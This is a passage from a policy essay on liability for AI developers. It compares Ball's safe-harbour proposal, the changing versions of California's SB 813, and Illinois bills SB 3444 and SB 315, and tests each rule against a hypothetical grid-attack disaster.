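Ball also suggests weaker versions. The protection could apply only to harm below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, the developer would get either a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care or no protection. Alternatively, the developer could get only the presumption for every claim, though Ball expects some developers would then decline to take part.

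### Objections to the proposal

The comparison with electricity is weaker for a developer that runs its own model, because it can watch for fraud in a way that an electricity company can't. Ball himself wants developers to monitor for illicit requests, among other safeguards. The comparison works better for a developer that has published its model's weights.

The spring example also overstates the danger. Under negligence, a developer is liable for foreseeable misuse only if reasonable care would have prevented it. Ball has a stronger argument when he says that nobody yet knows what courts will consider reasonable, but a legislature could reduce that uncertainty without abolishing negligence claims.

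Victims might also get nothing, because the person who misused the model, though still liable, may be impossible to find or have no money. American law protects vaccine makers from many lawsuits but gives injured people a separate compensation programme. Ball cites estimates that this programme passes 85% of the money to victims, compared with about half in ordinary injury suits. His outline includes no such programme for victims of AI misuse.

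The threat to revoke a private body's licence may not be credible. If one body certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose every major developer to lawsuits at once, and a government worried about competition with China might hesitate to do that. Revocation also wouldn't help the people whose injuries had led to it if developers lost protection only for later harm.

Ball calls the voluntary scheme a market test because developers could choose between it and ordinary liability. But this tests only which one developers prefer. A developer would gain most from the protection if it expected its customers to cause a lot of harm, and the people harmed would have no say in the choice.

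His version with a $500 million limit would keep some pressure on developers to prevent disasters, but it would remove liability for moderate harms, which are the harms that liability deters best.

### How California's SB 813 changed

California considered a similar idea in SB 813. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists the bill's sponsor as Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. The following month he replaced the whole text with a plan for AI, as the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

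| Version | Effect on an injury claim |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Certification is a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| 1 May 2025 | Certification creates a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| 5 January 2026 | No effect specified |
| 2 July 2026 | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Signed on 9 September 2026 | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

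The March 2025 version went further than Ball. It applied to injuries and property damage in general, including those that involved no misuse. Its only exception was for intentional misconduct, so even a reckless developer could have used the defence. It also wasn't limited to developers, so the pharmacy chain might have been able to use the defence if it had built its chatbot on a certified model.

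The presumption that replaced it in May applied only to developers and was much weaker than it may sound, because the victim in a negligence case already has to prove that the developer was careless. The presumption could still have swayed a jury, but the victim could overcome it with evidence that the court found contradicted it. It would have given developers little protection against a strict liability claim.

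The bill stalled in the Senate's budget committee later that month. It moved forward in January 2026 without the presumption and passed the Senate by 31 votes to 7. This suggests that protection from lawsuits was an obstacle, though the committee had also raised concerns about the cost to the state.

The rule that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim came from amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed for its hearing on 1 July. The committee describes the amendments only as a response to feedback from interested parties. Legislators kept the rule but removed much of the rest of the bill, including a new state commission that would have written safety standards.

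### What the signed law does

Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing them. These organisations can charge the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though an organisation that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please its client.

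No developer has to hire an assessor. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme "voluntary" and says the law takes effect on 1 January.

The clause on lawsuits makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant if the auditor followed a standard identified under the law, even if the developer didn't pass. If the auditor found that the pharmacy's model gave dangerous answers about children's doses and the developer ignored the finding, the audit could help the injured customer more than the developer.

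The clause probably changes little, because a court would often have considered an audit anyway. Meeting the standards gives a developer some help in court but doesn't guarantee protection from liability, and the law states that failing to meet one of them doesn't by itself make a company liable. This is close to the ordinary American rule.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that the law doesn't define the "identified standards" that now matter in court, and that voluntary audits could become something everyone expects. Both objections are fair. A victim's lawyer will surely ask why a rich developer didn't pay for an audit that its competitors had. That pressure could be useful if the audits are good, but it could also lead companies to buy the cheapest audit.

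Anthropic supported the bill because it wants independent experts to "check the homework" of developers. It distinguished ordinary audits, which look at a company's internal controls, from technical assessments of what a model can do. The distinction matters in court because the law defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Such an audit could show that a developer had a sensible procedure for testing its model without showing that the model was safe.

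The signed law also dropped a useful provision from the 2025 versions, which let the state revoke a certifier's status if a model it had certified caused significant harm. Developers answered for meeting the certifier's criteria, but the certifier answered for results, so it had a reason to keep those criteria strict. The signed law instead tells the agency to consider problems such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports and failures to follow appropriate standards.

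### Three bills in Illinois

Illinois legislators considered a much broader liability shield in 2026. Under SB 3444, the developer of a frontier model wouldn't be liable for "critical harms" if it had published the required reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer wouldn't need to pass an outside audit.

Oddly, because the bill focuses on critical harms, a customer who took a wrong dose could still sue, but the families of people killed in a disaster could not. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would instead impose strict liability for catastrophes.

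A supporter of SB 3444 could cite the judgment-proof problem and argue that regulation prevents disasters better than lawsuits do. But that argument holds only if the regulation is demanding, and a developer can publish an accurate report about poor safeguards without improving them. The bill's liability shield would also cover disasters that the largest developers could afford to pay for.

SB 3261, a transparency bill, would make large developers publish plans for protecting the public and children. A victim could then compare what a company promised with what it did.

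The bill that became law, SB 315, largely mirrors California's SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year and provide access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and disclose any conflicts of interest. The state's attorney general and emergency agency can read the report, while the public gets a summary. The committee doesn't mention any protection from lawsuits in return.

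OpenAI reportedly supported SB 3444 at first and later disavowed the liability shield, while Anthropic opposed the bill. The companies' positions on SB 315 are better documented, since the committee records that both publicly supported it. OpenAI's support for SB 315 may reflect a change of mind but doesn't confirm one, because a company can accept audits and still want protection from lawsuits.

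Anthropic supports audits, and in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further by calling for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for the power to block or reverse their release.

### One disaster under each rule

In a hypothetical disaster, a criminal uses a developer's public model to shut down a regional power grid in winter. The outage kills 150 people and causes $2 billion in property damage. The criminal has no money, but the developer could pay full compensation.

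The developer had published every required report, and a licensed private body had certified both the company and the model. But when a researcher reported a prompt that got past the model's safeguards, the staff misjudged how serious the problem was and took six weeks to fix it. Suppose a court would call this ordinary negligence, but not gross negligence or recklessness, and that fixing the problem promptly would have prevented the attack.

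| Rule | Does the developer pay? | Effect of its reports, audit or certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes | None |
| Ordinary negligence | Yes, if victims prove the careless delay | Evidence of care |
| SB 813 as signed | Yes, if victims prove the careless delay | A qualifying audit is relevant evidence |
| SB 813 in May 2025 | Yes, if evidence of the delay overcomes the presumption | The court begins by presuming reasonable care |
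| SB 813 in March 2025 | No | Complete defence |
| Ball's full proposal | No | Complete protection, because a customer misused the model |
| Ball's version with a $500 million limit | Yes, if victims prove the careless delay | At most a presumption of care |
| SB 3444 | No | Complete protection, even without the certificate |
| SB 315 | Yes, if ordinary negligence law applies and victims prove the careless delay | The yearly audit may help either side |

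If the developer doesn't pay, families, hospitals, insurers and taxpayers bear the loss, although none of them could have fixed the model's safeguards.

The developer wouldn't have the kind of protection Medtronic had, because no government agency approved the safeguards. If an agency had approved them in detail, and the developer had followed every condition, the families would have a much weaker claim. They might reasonably ask the agency for an explanation, but American governments are often immune from lawsuits over such decisions.

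Suppose instead that the managers understood the researcher's warning and left the flaw unfixed to avoid annoying customers. A court might well call this reckless, and the developer would then lose its protection under both Ball's proposal and SB 3444. The March 2025 version of SB 813 could still protect the developer unless the victims could show intentional misconduct.

The families may have trouble proving what the managers knew, because the evidence is in the company's messages. Under a shield with an exception for recklessness, they might have to make a convincing allegation before a court let them see those messages. Under ordinary negligence, they could start with the simpler claim that six weeks was too long. A legislature that wants a shield could therefore require a developer to disclose the relevant records before relying on it.

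### When a developer breaks its own framework

Suppose the developer had promised in its safety framework to fix any serious way around its safeguards within seven days, or else suspend access to the model. It took six weeks to fix this one and left the model online, and the criminal attacked in the fifth week.

A broken promise of this kind is strong evidence against a developer because it shows that the company knew about the danger and thought it could act within a week. The families would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted sooner, and that doing so would probably have stopped the attack. If the developer's only broken promise had been to publish a test report, and the report would not have changed what anyone did, the breach would barely help the families' case.

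American courts generally don't treat a company's own rules as the legal standard of care. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle in an Indiana shop, and the trial judge let the jury treat the company's manual as evidence of what Wal-Mart regarded as ordinary care. Indiana's Supreme Court ordered a new trial, reasoning that a company may choose to be more careful than the law requires, and that courts shouldn't discourage this by turning every internal rule into a legal duty.

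The same reasoning could help an AI developer that promised an unusually quick repair. If most careful developers needed three weeks, a company that promised one week and took two might not be negligent, but the six-week delay would be much harder to defend.

Breaking its own framework may be more serious for a large developer in California, because doing so may also violate SB 53. California courts can presume that someone who broke a law was careless if the law was meant to prevent the kind of injury that followed and to protect people like the victim. The families of those killed in the outage could argue that SB 53 exists to prevent catastrophes like this one. A customer who took a wrong dose would have a much weaker argument. The developer could reply that the legislature left enforcement to the state and didn't mean to turn company promises into a standard for private lawsuits, and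 courts would have to settle the dispute.

Certification could unfairly protect a developer that had stopped meeting the criteria. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, the model only had to be certified at the time of the injury. If the auditor visited in January, the developer broke its promise in February and the attack came in March, the developer might still have the defence. The families' rights would depend on how quickly the auditor noticed the breach. Ball's private bodies could also revoke a developer's protection for breaking their rules, but with one audit a year they might not discover the breach until after the disaster. A legislature could avoid this by making the developer prove that it was following the relevant criteria when the harm occurred.

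SB 3444 has a similar weakness, because its main condition is that the developer published its reports. A company that published a good plan but carelessly failed to follow it could still be protected from liability, unless its failure was reckless.

If courts punish broken promises severely, developers may make fewer promises or vaguer ones. To keep developers from benefiting from this, courts can hold those with vague frameworks to the same standard of reasonable care as those with precise ones, and regulators can require every framework to state a deadline for repairs.
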